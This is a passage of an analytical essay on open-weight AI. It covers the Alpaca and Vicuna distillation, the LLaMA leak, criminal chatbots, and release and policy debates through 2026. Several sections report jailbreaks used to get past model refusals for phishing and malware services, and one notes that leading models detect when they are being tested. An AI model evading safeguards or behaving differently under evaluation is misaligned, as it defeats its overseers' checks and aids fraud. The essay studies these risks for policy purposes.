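LLaMA could continue a piece of text, but Meta hadn't trained it to act as an assistant. Someone who typed a request might get a list of similar requests instead of an answer. On March 13, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, showed how cheaply a university team could change this. They worked in three steps:

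1. They took 175 instructions with suitable answers, which people had written for an earlier project called Self-Instruct.
2. They gave some of these as examples to text-davinci-003, a model OpenAI hosted, and had it write more. This produced 52,000 different instructions with answers, for less than $500 in API fees.
3. They fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on the new examples. This took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

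Alpaca's training was a form of distillation, with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the teacher. The $600 doesn't include the cost of training LLaMA or text-davinci-003, which other companies had already paid. OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models, which was one reason the team limited Alpaca to academic research.

The five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The test also favoured answers that read well. Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca often made things up, for example by naming Dar es Salaam, rather than Dodoma, as the capital of Tanzania.

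The team put a demonstration online with a filter for harmful content and a hidden statistical mark in the model's output. They later took it down, citing hosting costs and inadequate filters. By then they had published the data and the recipe.

### Vicuna and its unusual judge

LMSYS, a group of researchers from five universities, released *Vicuna* on March 30, 2023. They made it by fine-tuning the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared on a website. The conversations were longer than Alpaca's single questions and answers, so the team quadrupled the length of text the model could handle in training. Training took a day on eight GPUs and cost about $300.

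LMSYS thought that the questions used to test Alpaca were too easy to distinguish good chatbots. The team wrote 80 harder questions with GPT-4's help, then had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers and score each answer out of 10. Vicuna scored 638 points in total to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%, which is the source of the widely repeated claim of "90% of ChatGPT's quality". LMSYS called the test "fun and non-scientific" and found that GPT-4 was poor at judging code and mathematics. A model trained on ChatGPT's conversations could also have learned to imitate ChatGPT's style without gaining its knowledge.

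Even so, both projects showed how little work remained once someone had the weights. According to LMSYS, training the smallest LLaMA took 82,000 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning Alpaca took 24, or about 1/3,400 as many.

### Sharing a derivative model without sharing LLaMA

LLaMA's licence made it difficult for both teams to publish their model weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so publishing the complete Alpaca weights would have given everyone something very close to LLaMA. Taori and colleagues asked Meta for guidance and at first published only their data and code.

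On April 13, Tatsu Lab (2023), the Stanford group behind Alpaca, uploaded the difference between the two models instead. For each weight, the calculation is:

difference = Alpaca weight − LLaMA weight

If a weight was 0.512 in LLaMA and 0.509 in Alpaca, the published number is the difference, −0.003. Someone who has LLaMA can add the differences to its weights to recover Alpaca, but the differences alone are not a working model. Tatsu Lab's *Stanford Alpaca-7B* gives instructions for rebuilding the model from Meta's weights. LMSYS released Vicuna in the same way, and its *Vicuna Model Card* warns that the difference "cannot be used directly".

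Publishing only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's let researchers respect LLaMA's licence but couldn't enforce it. The method would have protected LLaMA much better if LLaMA hadn't leaked. People could rebuild Vicuna just as well from a leaked copy, and the European Open Source AI Index notes that one was "in wide circulation". Anyone who then posted the rebuilt Vicuna was in effect posting LLaMA too, because subtracting the public differences from it gives back the original weights.

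### What would have happened without the leak

Meta had also given LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, so what people built on the model did not necessarily depend on the leak. Neither Taori and colleagues at Stanford nor LMSYS said in their announcements how they got the weights. Both groups worked at universities, which Meta had invited to apply. The Stanford team also discussed its plans with Meta, which people using an unauthorised copy would have had little reason to do. It seems likely that the Stanford team had approval, but this isn't established for either group.

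| Work | What it depended on | Likely outcome without the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and Vicuna | Weights that university researchers could apply for | Much the same models, available to fewer people |
| llama.cpp | Meta's published code and Gerganov's earlier software | A similar program with fewer users at first |
| Experiments by people without approval | Leaked weights | A delay until an open-weight model of similar quality appeared |

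RedPajama, a reproduction of LLaMA's training data, gives some idea of how long that delay would have been. Meta had described the data in its LLaMA paper, and all of it came from public sources. The company Together and several partners followed that description and published RedPajama, which contained about 1.2 trillion tokens, in April 2023. Two researchers at Berkeley then trained a model, OpenLLaMA, on it, and by June they had finished a version as big as the smallest LLaMA.

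This suggests that the leak gave the public small models of this quality about three months early. Without it, the public would probably have waited a little longer for something like the largest LLaMA, until Meta published Llama 2 in July. These estimates may be too short, because excitement about the leaked model could have encouraged people to build open replacements sooner. But Together didn't need the leak to recreate the data, only Meta's paper.

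The benefits to research are clearer, though they don't depend much on the leak either. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists 11 examples of research using open models, including LLaMA, on subjects from privacy to medicine. One study, like the searches that Casper and colleagues described, used Vicuna to find attacks that also worked on closed commercial models. This helped developers find a weakness in their safeguards, but also showed attackers how to exploit it. University researchers could have done such work with approved copies, so the leak mainly helped people who wouldn't have qualified for one.

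### What criminals were using in 2023

The Stanford team warned in March that a public chatbot could make spam, fraud and disinformation easier, and the two senators who wrote to Meta in June had similar worries. Later that year, sellers on criminal forums began advertising unrestricted chatbots. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) investigated which models these products used. "Malla" is the paper's term for a malicious application built on a language model.

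Researchers searched 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 14 services for sale. They bought seven and got two more as free samples. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access. A seller offering "DarkBERT" became suspicious of their questions and refused to sell.

The researchers then searched Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where users can build and share chatbots. They tested suspicious chatbots with requests for malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites, and counted 198 that produced at least one usable result.

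| Model behind the chatbot | Access to the model | Number of chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Hosted by OpenAI | 174 |
| Claude-instant | Hosted by Anthropic | 14 |
| GPT-4 | Hosted by OpenAI | 6 |
| Claude-2-100k | Hosted by Anthropic | 2 |
| Pygmalion-13B | Open weights | 2 |

Closed models therefore powered 196 of the 198 chatbots. The chatbots' makers mostly used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The two exceptions may not have involved the leaked model. Lin and colleagues describe Pygmalion-13B as a version of the first LLaMA, but the page they cite is for Pygmalion-2-13B, which is based on Llama 2.

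The researchers identified the model behind seven of the services for sale. Six used OpenAI's models, and the seventh, FreedomGPT, used an altered version of Llama 2, which Meta had published deliberately. The researchers traced none of the services to the leaked LLaMA.

These services also showed that a host can cut off misuse by withdrawing a model. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working when OpenAI retired two older models on January 4, 2024, though the retirement wasn't aimed at misuse. FreedomGPT, which used open weights, was still running in March.

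The study probably overstates the share of closed models. Poe and FlowGPT offer users a menu of models, and GPT-3.5 was cheap and easy to choose. A fraudster running LLaMA on a private computer wouldn't appear on either site. The researchers also had to infer the models behind three services, partly with software that chose between six candidates. The software was right about 87% of the time in tests, but it couldn't have identified a model that wasn't on the list.

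### How well the criminal chatbots worked

FreedomGPT was less useful for crime than the better services based on OpenAI's models. Only 21% of its answers to requests for malicious code contained code that would compile, meaning a computer could turn it into a program it can run. For EscapeGPT, which used GPT-3.5, the figure was 67%. But code can compile and still not do what it is meant to do. When Lin and colleagues tested 22 programs meant to exploit two specific software flaws, none succeeded.

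They also asked 83 people to judge a mixture of genuine and phishing emails. The participants recognised 78% of the phishing emails from the criminal chatbots, against 69% of those written before ChatGPT's release. They also caught more of the chatbots' fake websites, 73% against 58%. Many of the chatbots' emails demanded account details or money urgently, which made people suspicious. These results do not support the fear that the chatbots had made phishing more convincing. However, the test left out senders' addresses and web links, and participants wrongly flagged more than a third of the genuine emails, so it may not show how people behave with a real inbox.

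The researchers also looked for the chatbots' output in real attacks. They found no close match among 71 recent phishing emails and 36,343 phishing web pages. For malicious code, they checked VirusTotal, a service that scans files for viruses, and found that nobody had reported exactly the same files. These are weak tests. A chatbot can write a different email each time, so even a successful criminal service might produce no match.

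WormGPT was the best-known criminal chatbot of 2023. Its maker told Krebs on Security (2023) that it had run on GPT-J since its launch. The weights of GPT-J, which is also the model behind GPT-4chan, had been public since 2021. If he was telling the truth, WormGPT did not depend on the LLaMA leak. But his word is the only evidence, and he declined to give further details about the models he used.

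He also claimed to have about 200 paying customers. Lin and colleagues traced payments of $28,325 to two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses between July and September 2023. Two hundred customers would have paid far more than that at €500 each, the lowest price Krebs on Security reports, though some may have bought a cheaper monthly plan or paid another way. The payments do show that people were willing to pay for an unrestricted chatbot, even one whose maker said it was no different from a jailbroken ChatGPT.

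Later cases show criminals and spies using stronger open-weight models. In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks reported on two newer products using the WormGPT name. One ran on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral, and the other on Grok, a model hosted by xAI. The following month, Ukraine's national computer emergency team described malware called LameHug, which used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba to generate commands to run on infected computers. The malware used a copy hosted on Hugging Face, so the attackers didn't have the privacy of running the model locally. These cases don't show how common such misuse is.

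### Testing LLaMA's marginal risk

How much the leak mattered depends on more than whether LLaMA could write a phishing email. Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step test for whether an open model makes a particular kind of harm worse. The table applies the test to phishing with LLaMA in spring 2023.

| Step | Phishing with LLaMA |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | A fraudster with little skill uses LLaMA to write emails tailored to each victim |
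| Existing risk | Phishing was already common, and fraudsters could write emails themselves, copy examples found online or use another model |
| Existing defences | Spam filters and browser warnings, which can catch human and machine writing |
| Evidence of added risk | No service in the Malla study traced to the leaked weights |
| Ease of new defences | Email companies can improve their filters, but Meta can't cut off someone running LLaMA at home |
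| Uncertainty and assumptions | Private use leaves few traces, and writing may not be the hardest part of the crime |

The LLaMA leak helped criminals only if they wanted to avoid hosted services and needed better writing than GPT-J could produce. ChatGPT was easier to use than LLaMA and generally wrote better, and jailbreaks could often get around its refusals. LLaMA's advantage over ChatGPT was privacy, since no company could read the prompts or close the account. GPT-J already offered that privacy, but it wrote worse than LLaMA. Some criminals probably met both conditions, but the sellers in the Malla study mostly accepted the risk of losing access to a hosted service.

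Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models didn't significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. LLaMA was weaker than the leading models of that time, so it is unlikely to have given people much dangerous information in 2023 that they couldn't already find online.

The test doesn't always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image models had considerably increased the harm from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users could adapt these models to depict a particular person, and could easily remove the safeguards. But they found little added risk from using open models to search for software flaws, because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the same models.

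Several of the paper's authors worked for organisations that publish or distribute open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, which gives them an interest in the answer. Still, their claims are fairly careful. They judged six of the seven earlier studies they examined to be incomplete, but said this didn't make those studies wrong. They also acknowledged that their test doesn't weigh risks against benefits or account for unforeseen dangers.

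### Whether missing evidence means missing harm

This picture may be too reassuring, because nobody was in a good position to see the harm. OpenAI can search its logs for fraud, but Meta can't see what someone does with LLaMA on a home computer. A phishing email also doesn't show which model wrote it. Researchers will therefore find misuse of hosted models more easily than misuse of downloaded ones, even if criminals use both equally.

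How much the lack of evidence should count depends on how likely investigators were to find misuse if it existed. Let p be the chance, before looking, that criminals used LLaMA on a significant scale, and d the chance that someone would have detected it. If nobody finds anything, the chance that it happened anyway is:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 1 − p]

Suppose that, before any search for evidence, the chance of significant misuse is 50%. If a search would detect such misuse 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 9%. If it would detect misuse only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 47%. These figures are invented, but the second case seems closer to the truth for private phishing.

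The sellers' choices are better evidence, because they don't depend on anyone catching LLaMA's output in a real attack. Sellers had every reason to look for the model that helped most with crime, and they could have used LLaMA derivatives from March onwards. Most of those whose models the researchers identified chose OpenAI instead. But a seller needs a product that many customers can use at once, while a lone fraudster might be content with a slow model on a laptop. The sellers' choices therefore suggest that LLaMA made little difference to criminal services in 2023, but they are much weaker evidence of what individuals did in private.

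It is also weak evidence about newer models. In the Malla study, the programs that failed to exploit software flaws came from 2023 chatbots. By April 2026, Anthropic was restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at exploiting such flaws. If the weights of such a model leaked, an attacker would get abilities that GPT-J and a search engine couldn't replace. A leak could still add little if equally capable open-weight models were already available, so a leaked model has to be compared with the tools that exist at the time.

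A careful comparison can still go out of date after release. Tse and colleagues use the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 to illustrate that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still jailbreak a model, and that later fine-tuning can weaken its safeguards further. They also warn that the leading models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so pre-release tests may not show how a model will behave afterwards. They recommend that developers decide in advance what changes would require a new assessment. For weights that are already public, a new assessment can still guide defences and later releases.

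## How the chance of a leak changes the choice to restrict or publish

People who agree that a gated download can leak still disagree about what a developer should do. Mark Zuckerberg has treated the ease of stealing weights as a reason to publish them. The two senators who wrote to him after the LLaMA leak wanted companies to keep tighter control. Before LLaMA leaked, Solaiman had called such gates technically unreliable but still thought they were worth having.

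### What advocates conclude from leaks

Zuckerberg made his argument in July 2024, when Meta published Llama 3.1. In the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway*, he wrote that America's adversaries were good at espionage, that stealing a model that fits on a thumb drive was fairly easy, and that most technology companies did little to prevent it. He argued that closed models would therefore reach China anyway, while American allies and smaller organisations went without them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 200 signatories, also warns that closed models "can be breached". In October 2026, intruders broke into the systems of Fireworks AI, one of the signatories.

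But an intelligence service that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, so ordinary fraudsters still can't use it, whereas publication gives it to everyone. Zuckerberg's argument also assumes poor security. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues describe 38 kinds of attack and five levels of protection, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to stop the most capable states. They recommend keeping weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. They doubt that companies can yet achieve the highest level, so Zuckerberg may well be right about determined states. His argument is much weaker for a developer who mainly worries about criminals.

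Senators Blumenthal and Hawley drew the opposite conclusion in their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023). They argued that, at least for now, a company can update a centralised model and respond to abuse more effectively, while criminals can keep using a published one indefinitely.

The main objection to restricting access to weights is that it hinders research. The senators acknowledged this, along with the danger that centralisation could entrench the largest companies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes that some of the institute's own safety research needs access to weights. Weights kept in-house can still be stolen, as NovelAI's were, but the developer has far fewer copies to protect.

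Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research organisation, was suspicious of the politics behind the senators' letter. He told VentureBeat that open source is an easy target because officials find it hard to control and closed-model companies see it as competition. His warning about motives is fair, but it doesn't help a developer judge whether a particular model is safe to publish.

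Solaiman makes a more modest case for restricting access. Even unreliable restrictions reduce the number of people who get the weights early. They may also deter people who wouldn't look for an illicit copy, and give approved recipients a reason to be careful. However, LLaMA's restrictions delayed wider access by only a week, and Chris Meserole's complaint that they ended up excluding only people who followed the rules is hard to answer.

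### A worked comparison with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows when Meserole's complaint should determine the choice between restricting and publishing a model. The numbers are invented, and the units are arbitrary. Suppose that publishing a model brings 100 units of lawful benefit and H units of harm. H includes only marginal risk, so it is close to zero for a model no more dangerous than those already available.

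- Open release is worth 100 − H.
- Hosted access is worth 20, and the weights never escape.
- A gated download is worth 30 if the weights stay with the approved recipients.
- A leak adds only 20 units of lawful benefit to the gated download, because most lawful users avoid leaked copies, but it causes 90% of the harm of publication.

If p is the chance of a leak, then:

value of a gated download = 30 + p(20 − 0.9H)

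The table uses values of p from the leak formula given earlier. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, p is about 2% for 20 recipients and about 63% for 1,000.

| Harm (H) | Chance of a leak (p) | Open release | Hosted access | Gated download | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.02 | 40 | 20 | 29.3 | Open release |
| 60 | 0.63 | 40 | 20 | 8.6 | Open release |
| 120 | 0.02 | −20 | 20 | 28.2 | Gated download |
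| 120 | 0.63 | −20 | 20 | −25.4 | Hosted access |

In the second row, the developer gets 30 if the gate holds. If it fails, the lawful benefit is 30 + 20 = 50 and the harm is 0.9 × 60 = 54, for a total of −4. The 8.6 is the average of these two outcomes, weighted by their chances. Publication would have caused slightly more harm, 60, but would have brought twice the benefit. A gated download that leaks can therefore bring most of the harm of publication with much less of its lawful benefit.

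When H is 120, publication does more harm than good. A gate with 20 recipients is the best option, because a leak is unlikely and researchers can do more with the weights than with hosted access. With 1,000 recipients, a gate is the worst option, worse even than publication.

The chance of a leak doesn't matter equally in both cases. When H is 60, a gate that could never leak would still lose to publication, by 30 to 40. The developer should publish because the benefits exceed the harm by enough, whatever the state of the gate. Above an H of 80, hosted access beats publication, and the chance of a leak decides whether the developer can also afford to hand out copies. A gated download then beats hosted access only if:

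p < 10 / (0.9H − 20)

| Harm (H) | Highest chance of a leak at which the gate is better | Most recipients, at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 11.4% | 120 |
| 300 | 4.0% | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 11 |

A developer that considers a model ten times as harmful should therefore approve about a tenth as many people, unless it can find people who are much more reliable.

### Which assumptions change the answer

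The rankings depend heavily on the invented numbers. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Case | New values | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leak adds 60 units of lawful benefit, not 20 | H = 60, p = 0.63 | Gated 33.8, hosted 20 | The gate overtakes hosting |
| A leak causes 50% of the harm, not 90% | H = 60, p = 0.63 | Gated 23.7, hosted 20 | The gate overtakes hosting |
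| Hosted access is worth 35, not 20 | H = 120, p = 0.02 | Hosted 35, gated 28.2 | Hosting overtakes the gate |
| Publication brings 150 units of benefit, not 100 | H = 120, p = 0.02 | Open 30, gated 28.2 | Publication overtakes the gate |

The LLaMA leak casts some doubt on the assumption that lawful users avoid leaked copies. Hobbyists began using llama.cpp within days of the leak, and many of them probably had no approval from Meta. A company with lawyers would be more careful. A leak therefore probably benefits personal experiments more than commercial products, and the benefit may be quite large for a model that mostly interests hobbyists.

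The harm from a leak depends on who would misuse the model. Takedown notices and the inconvenience of torrents deter casual troublemakers more than organised criminal groups. If the developer's main worry is amateur harassment, 50% may be a better estimate than 90%.

Hosted access would be worth more than 20 if the host offered the deeper tools that Casper and colleagues describe. But hosted weights can also leak, and a 10% chance of a leak, with the consequences assumed above, would reduce the value of hosted access from 20 to 11.2 when H is 120. Hosted access would still be much better than publication, so the possibility of a leak is a poor reason to publish a model that the developer believes is harmful.

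A specialised model such as DarkBERT would need different numbers, because both the benefit and the harm of publishing it are probably much smaller than for LLaMA.

### What a delay can achieve

A developer who restricts a model first can still publish it later, after learning more about the harm. These comparisons leave out that option because they treat the first decision as final. Suppose that H is equally likely to be 20 or 220. The average is 120, so publishing immediately would be worth −20 on average. If the developer hosts the model first and learns the value of H, it can publish if H is 20, for a value of 80, and keep hosting if H is 220, for a value of 20. The average is 50, minus whatever researchers lose by waiting.

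The delay is worth this much only if the developer learns something from it and the weights don't leak in the meantime, so hosted access suits this plan better than a gated download.

OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019. In February, it announced a model with 1.5 billion weights but published only a version with 124 million, saying that people might use the full model for deceptive news, impersonation and spam. It published a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on November 5.

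OpenAI used the time to arrange outside research, sharing the unpublished model with four partners under a legal agreement. Researchers at Cornell University, one of the partners, found that readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version with 774 million weights. This suggested that publishing the full model would add little to the risk of convincing fake text. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that fine-tuning GPT-2 could make it produce extremist propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output.

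By November, other people had made the restriction largely ineffective by publishing similar models, without any leak. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates from Brown University, published OpenGPT-2, a model the same size as OpenAI's. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. In September, the software company Salesforce published CTRL, which was slightly larger. OpenAI's restriction had kept models of this size from the public for about six months, although its release schedule lasted nearly nine.

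Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he would release his replication, but decided against it after discussing the matter with OpenAI and others. He also acknowledged that his model was weaker than the original. His choice shows that a developer's restraint can influence other people, but a single replicator who disagrees can end the delay.

It is hard to say whether the staged release prevented any harm. OpenAI reported in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, but that might be because the delay helped or because GPT-2 was too weak to cause much trouble. The research partnerships did produce useful information, the benefit assumed in the invented example.

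### How long a restriction lasts in 2026

GPT-2's restriction lasted until outsiders could build an equivalent. For today's most capable models, researchers can estimate how long that would take by comparing open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It measured this with an index that combines many benchmarks, on which the average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

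Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones by almost a factor of two, according to *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong. If so, a gap of four months would be closer to eight. But according to the same comparison, some companies run open models badly, which can make the models look worse in private tests.

Estimates of the lag are somewhat longer for hacking. AISI reported in July 2026 that the leading open models were four to seven months behind, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. It tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways.

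AISI first gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated attacks on computer networks. In one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the simulation results as weaker evidence because there were fewer simulations than short tasks.

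The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. It judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable overall as a model from December 2025 and about as good at hacking as one from February 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

AISI calls the gap a "preparation time". Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model with similar skills. This is a reasonable argument for delay only if defenders use the time. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how well the models would do against a well-protected organisation. They also don't show whether open models will soon match the unusually large improvement that AISI saw in April in two closed models,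 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

A short lag before someone else publishes an equally good model reduces both the benefit and the harm of publishing, so it doesn't follow that restriction is pointless. Suppose that the benefit and harm build up evenly until the other model appears. If the wait falls from 8 months to 5.5, the midpoints of AISI's two ranges, both fall by about 31%. If the benefit over 8 months is 100 and the harm is 120, the net harm falls from 20 to about 14, so the decision matters less but publishing is still the worse choice.

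The timing of the harm could change this. If most of it comes in the first few weeks, before defenders have repaired the flaws that a model can find, even a short delay prevents a lot of harm. If attackers need many months to adapt, a short delay prevents less.

The argument that someone else will publish soon can also help bring that release about, because each developer who reasons this way can use the last release as an excuse for its own.

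These lags are for general-purpose models, which several well-funded companies are competing to build. They are a poor guide for a specialised research model. Nobody has an obvious commercial reason to reproduce DarkBERT, so restricting access to it could matter for years unless someone leaks the weights or crawls the dark web again to train a similar model.

### Z.ai's two-week gate

Z.ai tried a much shorter delay in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners could use it earlier in controlled environments. In eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a company that works on AI safety in China, said he knew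 of no Chinese developer that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

This arrangement avoided the main weakness of LLaMA's restricted release, because the partners apparently got hosted access and had no copies to leak. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the weights after the two weeks ended, using the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

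Two weeks is very little time to repair software. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and volunteers maintain many such projects. A fix also gives users little protection until they install it. A later Epoch AI report describes how researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. They succeeded for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

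A developer who estimates H before publication has to consider what other people could train the model to do, as well as what it can do already. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's own description of its new model, says that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, which the company had already published, and that all of its improvements came from further training. The new model scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting flaws. Another organisation with enough money and expertise might have achieved a similar gain with the older weights.

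### Why Meta published Llama 2

Meta first offered LLaMA as a gated download, then released a model that almost anyone could get, and later began withholding some weights again. These changes might seem to show what the company learned from LLaMA.

| Date | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Gated download for approved researchers |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Free download for research and commercial use, under a licence |
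| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Hosted access |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open weights |

The leak could have influenced Meta's decision on Llama 2. VentureBeat argued that the leak, rather than Meta's official release, first gave developers around the world full access to a language model of this quality. Meta could see what they built with it, and that restricting access to the next model might achieve little, since the same people would want that one too.

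No public document appears to show that this was Meta's reason. On the day of the release, Zuckerberg explained it by saying that a more open ecosystem would "unlock more progress" (Fortune, 2023). The senators had asked Meta whether the spread of LLaMA had changed its policies, but no public answer is known. They also noted in their letter that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models important to the company's commercial success.

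The order of events also leaves open whether the leak led Meta to publish Llama 2's weights. Meta's plans for a commercial version became public only after the leak. But according to its technical description of Llama 2, training began in January 2023, before Meta had announced LLaMA, so the project itself can't have been a response to the leak.

Zuckerberg's statements about capability explain more of the later changes. The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI* reports that in 2023 he defended openness partly because the models were still limited, and accepted that Meta would have to reconsider if AI reached superintelligence. Two years later, according to Fortune (2025), he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source".

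Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights, and Epoch AI's table of models lists it as available only through an API. The table gives Muse Spark a score of 155.1 and Kimi K2.6, a strong open-weight model released the same month, a score of 151.6, but the margins of error overlap. Reuters described Muse Glimmer, which followed in August, as smaller than rivals' leading models and meant for a computer with a single graphics card.

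Meta seems to have published a less demanding model and kept a stronger one to itself. That fits a policy based on risk, but also a commercial policy of charging for the best model and giving away a smaller one. Zuckerberg has also promised bigger open models. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) attributes the return to open releases partly to Meta's new AI division being up and running, which is unrelated to leaks.

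### Government policy on open weights

Governments have mostly avoided banning open weights. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions, but it didn't rule them out for future models. It advised the government to collect evidence about marginal risk, decide in advance what would call for action, and keep the ability to act. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it works only if the government acts before a dangerous model is public.

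The European Union's AI Act encourages publication by exempting developers of open-source general-purpose models from preparing certain technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on their models. These developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

To qualify, a developer must make the weights public under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence limited to research or non-commercial use doesn't count. A developer that restricted access as Meta did with LLaMA would therefore not qualify, even if the weights leaked and became nearly as widely available as published ones.

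The exemption also doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a leading open model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24, a little over half the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, but the automatic rule could miss open models that are only months behind the best closed ones.

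Kimi K3, a successor to that model, set off a dispute in Washington in July 2026. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, offered hosted access on July 16. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the company published the weights late on July 27. The British and American testing institutes evaluated the model between those dates. The Decoder reports that K3 was well behind the leading US models at hacking but ahead of GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

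US officials were more concerned about how Moonshot had built its model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that they accused the company of covertly distilling Fable, a closed Anthropic model, but said they supported open weights in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts US companies from dealing with listed foreign firms without a licence. GZERO Media reported that Moonshot denied the accusation and that several researchers doubted it was technically plausible. If the accusation is true, Anthropic lost some of Fable's value without losing its weights, and better file security could not have prevented that loss.

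The main security argument against publishing such models, given in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, is that dangerous abilities could spread to groups other than governments. The newsletter preferred limiting China's access to advanced chips to punishing distillation. In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), the presidential adviser David Sacks warned against controls driven by fear and by companies seeking protection from competitors.

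The Microsoft letter appeared on July 24, in the middle of this dispute. Meta, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Anthropic didn't. The letter concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders also need capable models, and that publishing the weights lets more people find and repair flaws.

Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that he had never supported a ban on open weights. He argued that banning US businesses from using them would do little against cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He also doubted that openness always favours defenders. For example, someone might use a future model to make a dangerous virus quickly, while vaccines and other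 defences would take years.

Anthropic would benefit from restrictions on its competitors, but the proposal by Amodei, who runs the company, would apply to Anthropic too. The Next Web points out that Anthropic also has the most direct grievance, since officials say that Moonshot copied its model. The proposal makes sense even if one distrusts Amodei's motives, because a model that a company plans to keep in-house can still leak, so its developer needs to know in advance how much harm a leak could do.

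The disagreement about defenders is partly about speed. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence built against one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, also quoted in the article, answers that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't. Both can be right, because a large technology company may gain from a capable open model in the same month that a hospital becomes easier to attack.

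Legal action after publication would be difficult. According to Interconnected, Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, thinks courts might not let the government ban people from using weights they had freely downloaded. A court could treat the download as information, which has more legal protection than a commercial service. The government would have a stronger case against a US company that needed a contract with Moonshot to run the model.

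Officials therefore have the most influence before a developer publishes the weights, but US review doesn't yet focus on that stage. The White House's voluntary framework covers the hacking risks of certain closed models and reportedly leaves out open ones. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in July, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order could stop a host from running the model, but it couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded.
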